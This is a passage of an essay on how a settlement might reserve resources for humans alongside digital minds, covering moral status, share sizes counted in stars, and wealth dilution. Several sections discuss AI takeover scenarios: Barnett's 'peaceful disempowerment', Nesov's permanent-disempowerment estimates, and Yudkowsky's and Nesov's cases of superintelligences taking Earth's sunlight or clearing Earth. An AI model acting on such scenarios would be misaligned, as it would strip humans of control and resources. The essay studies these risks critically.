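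A defence based on bargaining power avoids these comparisons. Some contractarians think that fair terms are those that self-interested parties would accept given what each could do without an agreement. If humans held most of the power when they made the settlement, they could claim most of the resources, and digital minds would have a reason to comply, at least while the balance of power lasted. But the same reasoning would justify a tiny human share once digital minds were stronger. Shulman and Bostrom say that this approach comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to anyone who wants to help the weak, a group that may later include humans.

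Views that give extra weight to people who already exist are more promising. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the strict version by saying that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On this view, humans have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and might have a duty not to if doing so would harm people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom object that the view would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers thinks they conflate two claims, that creating a happy person is morally neutral and that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. Someone who accepts only the first could still object to a damaged climate, so the defence is stronger than Shulman and Bostrom allow.

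The main weakness of giving existing people extra weight is that it stops favouring humans once digital minds exist, because those minds are then existing people too. They could also use almost unlimited resources by paying to run faster, even if no new minds were created. A rule that favoured people alive at the time of the settlement would give no special protection to humans born later. Drafters could choose that date to favour today's humans, but they would need another reason to make the advantage permanent.

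The last argument for reserving a share is moral uncertainty, since someone who thinks utilitarians are probably right could still set resources aside for humans in case they are wrong. Whether her doubts justify a share depends on how she handles them. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that giving everything to digital minds would be a million units better than sharing, and a 90% chance that it would be 100 units worse. If she weights each outcome by its probability and adds the results, giving them everything comes out ahead by 99,910 units, although she thinks it is probably the wrong choice. If she instead lets each moral view direct some of the resources, humans get a share. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans, and think even 0.01% might satisfy most of what people want.

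A defence based on moral uncertainty could cover distant stars as well as existing property, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that humans matter more than digital minds. But it works only while whoever is in charge remains uncertain. A digital civilisation that became confident in utilitarianism would no longer have this reason to keep the human share. Drafters could use property rights to defend what people already own and moral uncertainty to justify reserving part of what nobody owns yet. They would still have to treat people without property as owners of an equal portion from the start.

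### Refusing to create super-beneficiaries

Humans could avoid the conflict by never creating beings with stronger claims than their own. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against creating "post-persons", enhanced humans whose moral status exceeds that of ordinary people. Shulman and Bostrom discuss an earlier version of his argument in connection with digital minds.

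Agar grants that small differences in ability do not affect moral status among humans. He compares this to the intermediate class at a language school, where the students differ but none differs enough to change class. A much larger improvement could still move someone to a higher moral status. We already recognise three levels of status, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons, so he thinks there is probably a level above ours in the vast range of possible minds. We could not describe that level properly because understanding it would take abilities that we lack.

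Agar then asks what post-persons could justifiably do to us. Most people think it can be right to sacrifice one person to prevent a catastrophe, but wrong to kill someone in a medical experiment merely to benefit others. Agar suspects that persons are protected from such experiments only because they have the highest status of anyone involved. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to treat human diseases, so post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us. They would also receive the benefits before we did, just as nobody would treat a monkey for Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient. He concludes that we should not risk creating post-persons, because we have no duty to create them.

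All this assumes that post-persons would never treat us worse than morality allowed. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) replies that the comparison with animals violates that assumption, because people often mistreat animals. If morality requires fair compensation, beings who always acted rightly might leave us no worse off. Douglas also imagines adding people to a world that has only animals. The people would make the animals' lives worse, but their own lives could be rich enough to justify creating them. In *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), Ingmar Persson similarly objects that Agar's argument is biased in favour of ordinary persons.

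Agar's argument is weakest where he explains why we may not sacrifice people for others' benefit. If people are protected because they can reason and hold each other to account, the arrival of cleverer beings would not remove that protection. The animal examples are not decisive, since many people think the experiments on monkeys are wrong.

Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, agrees with Agar but thinks that whether post-persons would sacrifice us matters more than whether they would be justified in doing so. Our treatment of animals suggests they might. This risk is a better reason for caution, because it applies even if nothing can have higher moral status than a human.

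Refusing to create super-beneficiaries would preserve the human claim only if every company and government refused. It would also be hard to reconcile with a promise of uplift, because a settlement that let people expand their minds without limit could turn some of them into the kind of enhanced humans Agar feared. Douglas counts the benefit to those people as a reason in favour of enhancement, but anyone who declined it would be more vulnerable.

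### Rules that humans would accept for themselves

If people create digital minds anyway, a settlement will have to treat them fairly. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience also have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of (the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination) or only in how they came into existence (the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination).

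Under these principles, a conscious emulation with the same experience as its human original would count for as much as the original, so a settlement could not give it a smaller share merely because it runs on chips. But the principles apply only to minds this similar, and most digital minds would be very different from us. Mathers adds that the substrate principle is badly named, because someone who believed that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept it and still deny that any digital mind has interests. Drafters who rely on the principle would have to say how to decide which minds are conscious.

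Shulman and Bostrom propose judging a rule for minds that differ from humans by asking whether we would accept the same rule among humans with the same abilities. They imagine people who could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or making parents post a bond large enough to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, they would probably have to share their votes with their copies. By this test, similar limits on digital minds would be acceptable.

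The test can help drafters choose between kinds of reserved share. Suppose a settlement divided a fund equally among everyone alive on a certain date and made later copies live on their original's portion. Humans who could copy themselves might well accept this, since nobody could take a neighbour's portion by making more copies. The rule would be hard on a copy that never asked to exist, so the original should also have to post a bond. Few would accept a settlement that gave nothing to anyone able to copy themselves, including people who never did. The test therefore supports protecting human portions from other minds' reproduction, but not excluding digital minds from the original division.

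Shulman and Bostrom also compare humans to minorities that societies protect at great expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The elderly and the disabled are the useful precedents because they receive care and can still vote. White rhinos and the royal family are protected but have almost no power, so defending a reserved share by comparison with them could easily leave humans in an ornamental role.

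### Whether AIs should inherit the future as children do

Some people think the search for a human privilege is a mistake. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, points out that we let children grow up, gain their freedom and become powerful. If an AI has the kind of mind that would entitle a human to the same freedom, he sees no good reason to deny the AI that freedom. He expects advanced AIs to have complex preferences and inner lives, and doubts they will care only about something trivial such as the digits of pi.

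Barnett defends "peaceful disempowerment", his term for gradual, nonviolent relative disempowerment. He does not defend violent takeover or the theft of human wealth. He accepts that AIs are less predictable than children, so people should extend AIs' freedoms gradually. He also thinks that AIs with legal freedom would have less reason to rebel, but nobody has been able to test this prediction on minds of this kind.

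One commenter questioned how AIs would get rich enough to take over peacefully. Barnett had compared humans to aristocrats who lost their dominance in the Industrial Revolution, but other people overtook the aristocrats by earning money. AIs that could be copied cheaply would probably earn little more than their running costs, while humans would start with all the wealth. If the commenter is right, peaceful disempowerment would require humans to give away a great deal of wealth, or governments to pay AIs an income and control how many AIs people could create.

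The comparison with children is a good argument against giving humans everything for ever, but a much weaker one against giving them something. Parents keep their homes and votes when their children turn eighteen, and children inherit their parents' property only because the parents die. Barnett's own standard for AI freedoms is a greater threat to a reserved share. He wants the set of freedoms and limits that maximises the welfare of humans and AIs together. If AIs were super-beneficiaries, that standard could justify taking away the property he wants humans to keep, so a settlement would have to protect property separately.

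### Designing minds that agree to the terms

Humans might try to secure their share by creating digital minds that want them to have it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that wish to uphold the settlement and to build successors that do the same. This would make the human share far more stable. The minds would also approve of it, but their approval would be problematic because someone had designed them to give it.

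We would probably object if parents genetically engineered their children to respect the family's property. Shulman and Bostrom see two ways in which designing digital minds differs. Parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, but a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the ones her parents chose. A digital mind could avoid that conflict if its designers gave it a mild preference for respecting humans and otherwise left it free to pursue its own life.

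Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers the more extreme case of AIs that want only to serve humans, enjoy it, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave whenever they liked. He argues that creating them would still damage their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves, for two reasons. First, everything they wanted would depend on what some human wanted. Bales compares them to a wife who devotes herself entirely to serving her husband, and points out that even the most servile human keeps many independent wishes, while these AIs would have none. Second, a being lacks full autonomy if it wants something because that suits its creator, regardless of what it wants.

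The first objection would not apply to a mind with a mild preference for the human share, since its life would not revolve around serving anyone. The second might still apply, because humans would have installed that preference for their own benefit. Bales thinks, however, that a creator can choose a being's goals without harming its autonomy if the creator has the being's flourishing in mind and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. He also thinks other considerations could outweigh a loss of autonomy. Preventing a war between humans and digital minds might be one of them.

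Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, want AIs to be free to explore values other than those humans might impose, and worry most about AIs that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. Barnett makes a similar distinction when he imagines engineered humans. He accepts making them peaceful and law-abiding but objects to making them live for someone else's benefit. Drafters could respect that distinction by asking designers to give AIs a general disposition to keep fair agreements instead of devotion to humans.

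Even then, the minds' consent would be weak evidence that the terms were fair, because designers could also build minds that consent to unfair terms. Drafters would learn more by asking digital minds that had no built-in preference for human privilege and could refuse without being deleted or retrained. If those minds rejected terms that the engineered majority accepted, the drafters should reconsider the terms before creating more minds to approve them.

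## Setting the size of the share

Once drafters have decided that humans may claim a reserved share, they have to put a number on it. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Humans get 100% of resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" argues that giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% comes close to satisfying both total utilitarians and ordinary humans. To a total utilitarian, who judges a future by the sum of the well-being in it, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. To an ordinary human, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything.

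### Why 0.01% can look generous

Total utilitarians value resources almost linearly. Twice as much matter can support about twice as many happy minds, so giving up one part in 10,000 loses them about one part in 10,000 of what they care about. Most people want things like health, comfort, safety and a long life, and a tiny part of the cosmic endowment would provide nearly all of that.

The 90% is a rough judgement, but a simple calculation gives a similar figure. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, and that a civilisation capturing the light of every star it could ever affect would have about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. That is about 33.5 tenfold increases. If each one improved human life by the same amount, humans with 0.01% of the total would miss only the last four and would have 88% of the possible improvement. If people's wants ran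 out sooner, the figure would be higher.

Both sides would therefore have good reason to agree on the split before they knew who would end up in charge. An even chance of getting everything or nothing would give each side, on average, only half of what it wanted, while the split would guarantee utilitarians 99.99% and humans 88%. Whoever took charge would no longer have this reason to keep the agreement, which is why Shulman and Bostrom think a good division is easier to describe than to maintain.

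The calculation supports a share of 10% about as well as one of 0.01%, though. With 10%, humans would have 97% of the possible improvement and utilitarians would have 90% of what they wanted. One standard bargaining rule, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If humans would otherwise stay at today's level and utilitarians would get nothing, the product is almost the same for 0.01% (0.88) as for 10% (0.87), and it is highest when humans get about 1.4%.

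All of this assumes that humans want only welfare. Someone who wanted as many human descendants as possible would value resources linearly, as a utilitarian would, and someone who wanted influence would care mainly about the size of the human share relative to everyone else's.

### Three minimum levels, counted in stars

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest three minimum levels for humanity's part in a good outcome. They offer them tentatively, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before:

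- Everybody gets access to at least a fantastically good life, with the option of developing into something posthuman.
- Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of all the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to it.
- Present humanity controls a significant fraction of all accessible natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, with a broad distribution.

The guarantee of a good life does not specify an amount of resources, and a settlement could meet it while leaving humans with no say in anything. It does include posthuman options, which could require a lot of resources. The other two levels are easier to compare if we convert them to stars. We assume 4 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each, or 4 × 10²⁰ stars in all, shared equally among 8 billion people. The last column uses Ord's estimate of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars instead.

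| Human share | Part of the whole | Stars per person | Stars per person, Ord's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quadrillionth each | 0.0008% | 400,000 | 1 million to 100 million |
| Shulman and Bostrom's split | 0.01% | 5 million | 12.5 million to 1.25 billion |
| A tenth for present humanity | 10% | 5 billion | 12.5 billion to 1.25 trillion |

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov uses a figure of 4 billion galaxies, citing Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). But Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density of galaxies is uncertain. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, five times the total assumed here.

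Part of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about travel speed. The amount of matter within reach grows with the cube of speed, so Ord's 20 billion galaxies would shrink to 4 billion for craft averaging 58% of the speed of light, and to 20 million at 10%. Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes launched at 50%, 80% and 99% of the speed of light. These probes get their speed from a fixed launcher and carry fuel only for braking, so the expansion of space slows them, whereas Ord allows for craft that stop and accelerate again. Four billion galaxies is therefore a cautious assumption, but a different count would change the number of stars per person, not the human percentage.

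The percentage also depends on what counts as a resource. According to Ord, dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows whether a civilisation could use either. A treaty that promised humans a certain number of stars would leave all of that matter to digital minds if they learned how to use it. Drafters could avoid this by reserving for humans a percentage of all matter and energy, including forms that nobody can use yet.

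### Enough to live on, too little to decide much

One quadrillionth of the reachable starlight is about 4 × 10³¹ watts, roughly three billion billion times the power that all of humanity uses today. Anyone with that much could have anything money can buy. But if every human had this share, digital minds would still have 125,000 times as much as all humans combined. The ratio would be about 10,000 under the 0.01% policy, and nine if humans held a tenth.

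These ratios matter most in a conflict. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to resources in space could quickly outgrow one without them and eventually leave it powerless. An opponent with nine times as many resources as humans might prefer to negotiate, particularly if it has rivals. It is hard to imagine humans deterring an opponent with 10,000 times as many, unless they had allies among the digital minds.

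Peaceful decisions raise the same difficulty. Suppose votes on shared matters are allotted in proportion to resources, humans all vote the same way, and the digital vote is equally likely to split in any proportion. With 10% of the votes, humans would decide about one result in nine. With 0.01%, they would decide about one in 10,000. If digital minds voted independently, close results would be more common and a small human bloc would decide the result more often, but copies of the same mind would probably vote together.

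Defenders of the smaller share could reply that 0.01% of the endowment is still 400,000 galaxies, and that humans who ruled them would have more than symbolic power. People could indeed decide what laws to live under and what minds to create across a territory far larger than anything in human history. But they would keep that power only as long as their neighbours left them alone, and human wishes would barely affect what weapons the neighbours built or whether they respected the border. Ord calculates that the expansion of space will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in about 150 billion years, after which no disaster could spread between them. Until then, a small human territory would need protection from the outside.

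Where the share lies also affects what humans could do with it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total utilitarians do not care where or when good things happen, so their part could consist mostly of faraway galaxies in the distant future. Humans who do care could then have the nearby ones, and both sides would give up less in a compromise. But humans would have complete control near home and no influence anywhere else. The Local Group has only 55 galaxies, or about three billionths of Ord's total, so even a quadrillionth of that total for each human would extend far beyond it. Drafters who wanted humans to have some say everywhere could instead reserve a small part of every cluster for them, but that would create many more borders to defend.

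### Nesov's argument about matter

Nesov expects a powerless humanity to live extremely well but lose almost all of its potential, whereas most people who worry about such a future imagine humanity poor or mistreated.

Nesov attributes people's bad treatment of other species to two causes. Some species die out because protecting them takes too many resources, and farm animals suffer because people get something useful out of them. Mature superintelligences would have no use for humans, so they would have no motive to keep them in bad conditions, and preserving humanity would take very few resources. Nesov thinks even slight concern for human welfare would be enough, and compares it to the concern most of us would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if we could save it using almost no resources. He thinks AI systems might acquire this much concern from training on human writing,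 or from attempts at alignment that only partly succeed.

Once technology is as advanced as it can get, ideas and equipment no longer limit what anyone can do. A superintelligence could give humans the best lives possible with whatever resources they had, and doing so would use hardly anything beyond those resources. Matter stays scarce, because the speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit how much anyone can ever collect. Digital minds cannot use any galaxy reserved for humans, so Nesov expects them to be generous with everything except matter.

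Limiting the matter available to a mind also limits how much it can compute. *On Eating the Sun* explains this with a thought experiment by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who imagined the best possible computer with a mass of one kilogram. The number of calculations it could do each second has a limit proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Its memory is also limited. A mind with a thousand times the mass could therefore have a limit a thousand times higher. Nesov adds that humans with little matter could never grow to match the strongest AIs, and that their civilisation would have to shrink or end earlier as resources ran out in the very distant future.

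He puts the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the cosmic endowment at perhaps 2%, the chance of extinction at 20%, and the chance of a future that seriously distorts what people would have wanted at 1%. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. These are his own guesses, and he offers no model for them. He also uses the argument to support a long delay in building such minds, which concerns timing rather than the size of the share.

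One reader asked why intelligent beings should always want more, when so many human traditions teach restraint. Another answered that beings who wanted little would probably not stop others from taking more, and would lose ground to them. A third observed that the heads of trillion-dollar companies are generally less ruthless than drug dealers, so the greediest do not always win. Strong laws may explain why. If digital minds had similar laws, humans might keep a large share without having to outcompete anyone for it.

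Nesov's argument about growth requires a much smaller share than the argument about influence does. He notes that a mind spread over several stars would have to wait years for signals to cross between its parts, so a person who wanted to grow as large as a fast-thinking mind can be would need roughly the matter that can be gathered around one star. A star for each of 8 billion people is two parts in 100 billion of the endowment. Any share in the table would cover this many times over, so even a quadrillionth of the endowment per person could pass the growth test for individuals while giving humanity almost no part in decisions outside its own territory. A settlement that kept humans in comfort on Earth, with a few buildings full of computers, would fail both tests.

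### Whether a small share is a safe one

A modest claim on resources may not be more secure just because granting it would mean giving up little. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the similar claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room for everyone. He does so in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

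Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault will not send $77 to a stranger merely because he can easily afford it. A superintelligence with no interest in humans would do slightly better by taking all the light. As in the example of the Minds and their widgets, humans could not count on trade to get the light back.

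Some superintelligences might be content with less, but Yudkowsky thinks one that was not would be enough. He says that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Firms earn more from systems that work hard on difficult problems, so he does not expect the market to produce only easygoing ones.

Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only superintelligences that do not care about humans. He says that if one did care, the size of the solar system would not matter much. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies would need 800 billion watts. That is about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food in fields takes far more.

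Some readers replied to Nesov's analogy that rich people do pay for things they have no use for, such as endangered species and old buildings, and that humans would survive if AIs spent a similar fraction of their wealth on them. Others were less reassured. They noted that Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11 rocket engines from the seabed and gave them to the Smithsonian, but the public did not choose the gift. They also noted that Indigenous peoples and extinct species did not get enough help even when many people wished them well. Nesov replied that billionaires face far more good causes than they can afford, whereas humanity as a whole would be a conspicuous and cheap cause. He agreed that this works only if the AIs care at least a little.

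Another reader thought that this left a very narrow target, because humans would die out if AIs cared slightly less, and AIs would share real power with them if they cared slightly more. The target seems wider to me, because keeping humans alive would take many orders of magnitude fewer resources than giving them a tenth of everything. A mind could be willing to do the first without being anywhere near willing to do the second.

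Drafters should not give up most of a claim in the hope that the remainder will be safe. Digital minds indifferent to humans would take a small share as readily as a large one. Only minds that cared somewhat about humans would be more willing to honour a promise if it left humans a smaller share. A larger share is more tempting to seize, but it also gives its owners more resources to defend it.

A percentage alone is also not enough. In the replies, Nesov suggests that a stingy superintelligence could clear Earth for industry and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He grants that this would kill everyone now alive, but it would preserve what he calls the future of humanity, which need not include any biological humans. Digital minds could then meet the percentage by giving a distant galaxy to reconstructed humans. To prevent this, a settlement should explicitly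 reserve Earth and its sunlight, and give the share to living people rather than to humanity in the abstract.

### Dividing the share among humans

The table assumes that everyone gets the same amount. Humans might instead divide their share in proportion to present wealth. Suppose the richest 1% of people own half of everything and the poorest half own 1% between them. If the human share were 10%, the richest 80 million people would get an average of 250 billion stars each, about as many as there are in the Milky Way. The poorest 4 billion would get an average of 100 million each, and anyone who owned nothing would get nothing. Unequal returns on wealth could widen these gaps.

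Guaranteeing everyone a quadrillionth of the whole before dividing the rest by wealth would use only one part in 12,500 of a 10% share. The rich would hardly notice the difference, and nobody would be poor. But this would repeat the 99.99 to 0.01 split within humanity. Poorer people would live well but have little influence compared with the rich, just as humans as a whole would compared with digital minds. If a large share is meant to give influence to humanity and not just to its richest members, most of it has to be divided equally per person.

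Bostrom and Shulman's call for a broad distribution still allows sizeable private returns to AI developers and investors, but the amounts need to be set carefully. If one million of them together received a tenth of a 10% human share, each would have 4 trillion stars, nearly 900 times as many as each other person. Drafters could cap such rewards, or provide them as goods and comforts that carry no votes.

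People not yet born need a portion too, and population growth can quickly exhaust even an enormous share. If the human population grew by 1% a year and kept dividing its stars equally, 400,000 stars per person would fall to one after about 1,300 years. Starting with 5 billion each would extend that only to about 2,250 years. Reserving half the share for newcomers would cover only one doubling of the population, which takes about 70 years at that rate.

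Even a larger share would therefore need a rule about births. Parents could endow each child from their own portion, as originals would for their copies. Children with many siblings would start with less, but a guaranteed minimum of one star each would protect their chance to grow, as long as the reserve behind it lasted. Saving matter for later generations need not waste it. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and that the same energy could support far more computation when the universe is colder, if anyone can build hardware that works at those temperatures.

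Bostrom and Shulman also consider giving a share to the dead, who might benefit if others carry out their wishes, promote their values or build more or less accurate replicas of them. They think it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, and very plausible that the dead should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. If about 100 billion people have died, 1% of a 10% share would give each of them 4 million stars and leave the living with 99% of the human share. Equal treatment would leave the living with only about 7%. Since the dead cannot say what they want, whoever interpreted their wishes would control the other 93%.

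## Choosing assets that keep their relative value

If a settlement gave humans a tenth of all wealth, they would still have a tenth a century later only if their holdings grew as fast as everyone else's. Dilution happens when a holder's share shrinks because other holdings grow faster, even though nothing is taken from that holder.

### Living on investments in the age of em

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed picture of humans living off a digital economy. Hanson assumes that brain emulations, or "ems," become cheap before any other kind of AI reaches human ability. Employers copy the most productive ems until almost all wages fall to at most about four times the cost of running an em. Humans cannot compete at that price, so they all have to retire. The economy doubles every few weeks.

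Humans would fund their retirement from property. In the abstract of his chapter on humans, Hanson notes that people originally owned everything the em economy grew from, so as a group they could keep a great deal of real estate, shares, bonds and patents. He expects total human wealth to rise fast while the human fraction of all wealth falls. He advises diversifying away from wages before ems arrive. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said the change could take as little as five years once it began. Anyone with no money to invest by then would have little chance of earning any later.

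Hanson describes these humans as marginalised. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) called this a bizarre word for people who live comfortably on their dividends, but their comfort does not give them influence. They live far from the cities where ems run the economy, and a typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as they do. If the economy doubled every three weeks, it would grow more than 100,000-fold between annual shareholders' meetings. A company would have carried out its plans by the time its human owners voted on them.

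### Why capital has needed workers

Hanson treats human investors mostly as a group. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ask which investors would end up owning the most. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow indefinitely, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

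Capital is everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a factory's machines. Until now, capital and labour have been complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate capital, each unit earns less, and wages rise because each worker has more to work with. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new well earns more, but if they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income shrinks.

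Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and capital per worker doubles. In the standard model, capital's share falls to 25% if the elasticity is 0.5, but rises to about 49% if it is 2. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in capital would raise its share to 87%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

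They expect full automation to change this. Robots could use the third hammer, and robot factories could build more robot factories, so extra capital would stay useful no matter how much there was. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%. People might still have jobs, but a shortage of workers would no longer limit production, because every product would have a machine-made alternative acceptable to buyers.

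After that, wealth would depend on what people started with, how much they saved and how they invested. The rich would have an advantage in all three. In the United States, the wealthiest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. Small investors cannot easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Trammell and Patel also think most wealth will eventually belong to people who invest roughly according to the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investment is equally likely to triple or become worthless. Someone who stakes everything each time will eventually lose it all, and someone who never invests gains nothing. Someone who stakes a quarter of her wealth each time increases her wealth by about 6% a round in the long run, the fastest rate available. Over a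 long enough time, investors like her would own nearly everything.

A family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back in such an economy. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the winners to restrict what they and their heirs can do with their wealth, for example with trusts that limit spending. They were writing about inequality among humans, but designers could give a digital mind the patience and self-control this requires. It would not have to die and divide its estate, and it might want only to accumulate more.

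### How fast a human lead could disappear

A simple formula shows what happens when humans save less than digital owners:

H(t) / D(t) = [H(0) / D(0)] × exp(−(gD − gH)t)

H and D are human and digital wealth, gH and gD are their continuous annual growth rates, and t is the number of years. The ratio depends on the gap between the two growth rates, so however fast human wealth grows, it will shrink relative to digital wealth if digital wealth grows faster.

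Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and digital owners with 1%, and both earn 30% a year on it. Humans consume a tenth of their income and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 27% a year. Digital owners consume nothing, so theirs grows by 30%. At that three-point gap, the two sides have equal wealth after ln(99) / 0.03, or about 153 years. Humans would by then be nearly a billion billion times richer than when they started, but their share would keep falling, reaching 1% after about 306 years.

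Physical limits would end such growth first. If energy use rose in proportion to wealth, the economy would need the Sun's entire output after about 114 years, when humans would still own 76%. Further growth would require ships to reach other stars. Even if the ships travelled at close to the speed of light, the volume they could reach would be growing by only about 0.3% a year after 1,000 years.

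These limits slow dilution but may not stop it. As long as both sides earn the same return, the ratio of human to digital wealth depends on the total amount of growth, not on how long it takes. If humans consume a tenth of their income, every tenfold increase in digital wealth cuts the ratio by about 21%. Ord's figures leave room for about 33.5 tenfold increases in total energy use. Humans who kept consuming a tenth of their income throughout that growth would end up with less than 3% of everything.

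The assumption that reduces the human lead most is that human spending keeps pace with income. If humans never spent more than they did in the first year, their lead would fall from 99:1 to about 89:1 and then stop falling. If they increased their spending by 10% a year forever, they would still keep a lead of about 84:1, because with returns of 30% their wealth would soon be far larger than their spending. Humans could therefore live better every year and keep nearly all of their share, as long as their spending grew more slowly than their wealth.

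All this assumes that humans earn the same returns as everyone else. If humans' funds earned 27% after fees while digital owners earned 30%, the digital owners would catch up after the same 153 years, even if humans consumed nothing.

### The landed aristocracy

Europe's landowners faced a similar change. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the capital and controlled most governments. Industry needed huge investments in factories, canals and railways, so the landowners seemed well placed to own the new economy too. Within about two centuries they lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

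One explanation is that the important kind of capital changed. A field's yield was predictable, so a landlord could set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant produced beyond what the tenant needed to live on. A factory's profits were much harder for an outsider to predict. Landlords didn't know what a site was worth to an industrialist, so the industrialist kept most of the gain and reinvested it.

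Landowners could have bought shares in every new industry, but much of the growth came from firms that had only just started, and the owners of a profitable mill could often build the next one without outside money. Index funds today also miss most start-ups, because they hold established companies. These small losses compound. If the original owners lost 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they would own only about half the economy after 69 rounds.

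Jan Kulveit made a similar argument against Trammell and Patel, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Dos Capital*. Kulveit expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero because AIs would understand the new industries better than human investors would, just as industrialists understood factories better than landlords did.

Many European noble families lost their property in revolutions and land reforms, so the reply that nobles' heirs are still rich on average is true mainly of the families who kept theirs. Rich heirs are also poor evidence of influence, since few of them govern anything.

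A better reply is that human owners might have AIs of their own. If those AIs were as capable as any rival and completely loyal, their owners would not be at an information disadvantage. It would be as if many of the best industrialists had devoted their careers to enriching the aristocracy. This reply works only if the AIs managing human property stay loyal.

It would also help to know why landowners did not defend their position together. Many gained personally from industry, so they had little reason to protect their class. Humans could make the same choice. A family might do very well by selling its farm to a company owned by digital minds, but if millions of families did so, humanity would gradually lose its land.

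### Three criticisms of Trammell and Patel

Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks they also assume, without saying so, that humans will remain the main owners of capital, will keep investing sensibly when other minds far outmatch theirs, and will have governments able to collect taxes. He finds it odd that they expect charitable trusts to own more and more capital but do not consider AIs as owners. If the law let AIs own property, he would expect them to end up with all of it.

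He worries less about inequality among humans. If he and his loved ones could stop ageing and he had 1,000 times his present wealth, he would not mind other people owning galaxies. But he accepts that people are often right to fear inequality, because wealth turns into power. One reader quoted his remark about galaxies back to him as the words of a man about to be killed by his galactic neighbours.

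The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share of income can fall to zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital grows without limit. Unlimited growth requires each new machine to earn more than it costs to own, however many machines there already are. Rapid progress makes this harder by making old equipment obsolete. If AI hardware lost 30% of its value a year and savers wanted a 3% return for waiting, every new machine would have to earn more than 33% a year for ever. If returns dropped below that, capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

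Workers who earned the remaining 20% or 30% could still bargain, but they might not be human. In Hanson's scenario, wages' share of world income rises, but ems earn those wages. Albrecht's result would protect human influence only if people could do some work more cheaply than digital minds.

Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will save less until returns rise enough to cover the tax, and workers with fewer machines will earn lower wages. This objection is strong while most people live on wages, but weaker in the future that Trammell and Patel fear, where returns stay well above what savers require. A moderate tax would then slow the growth of capital without stopping it, and people would earn little from wages anyway.

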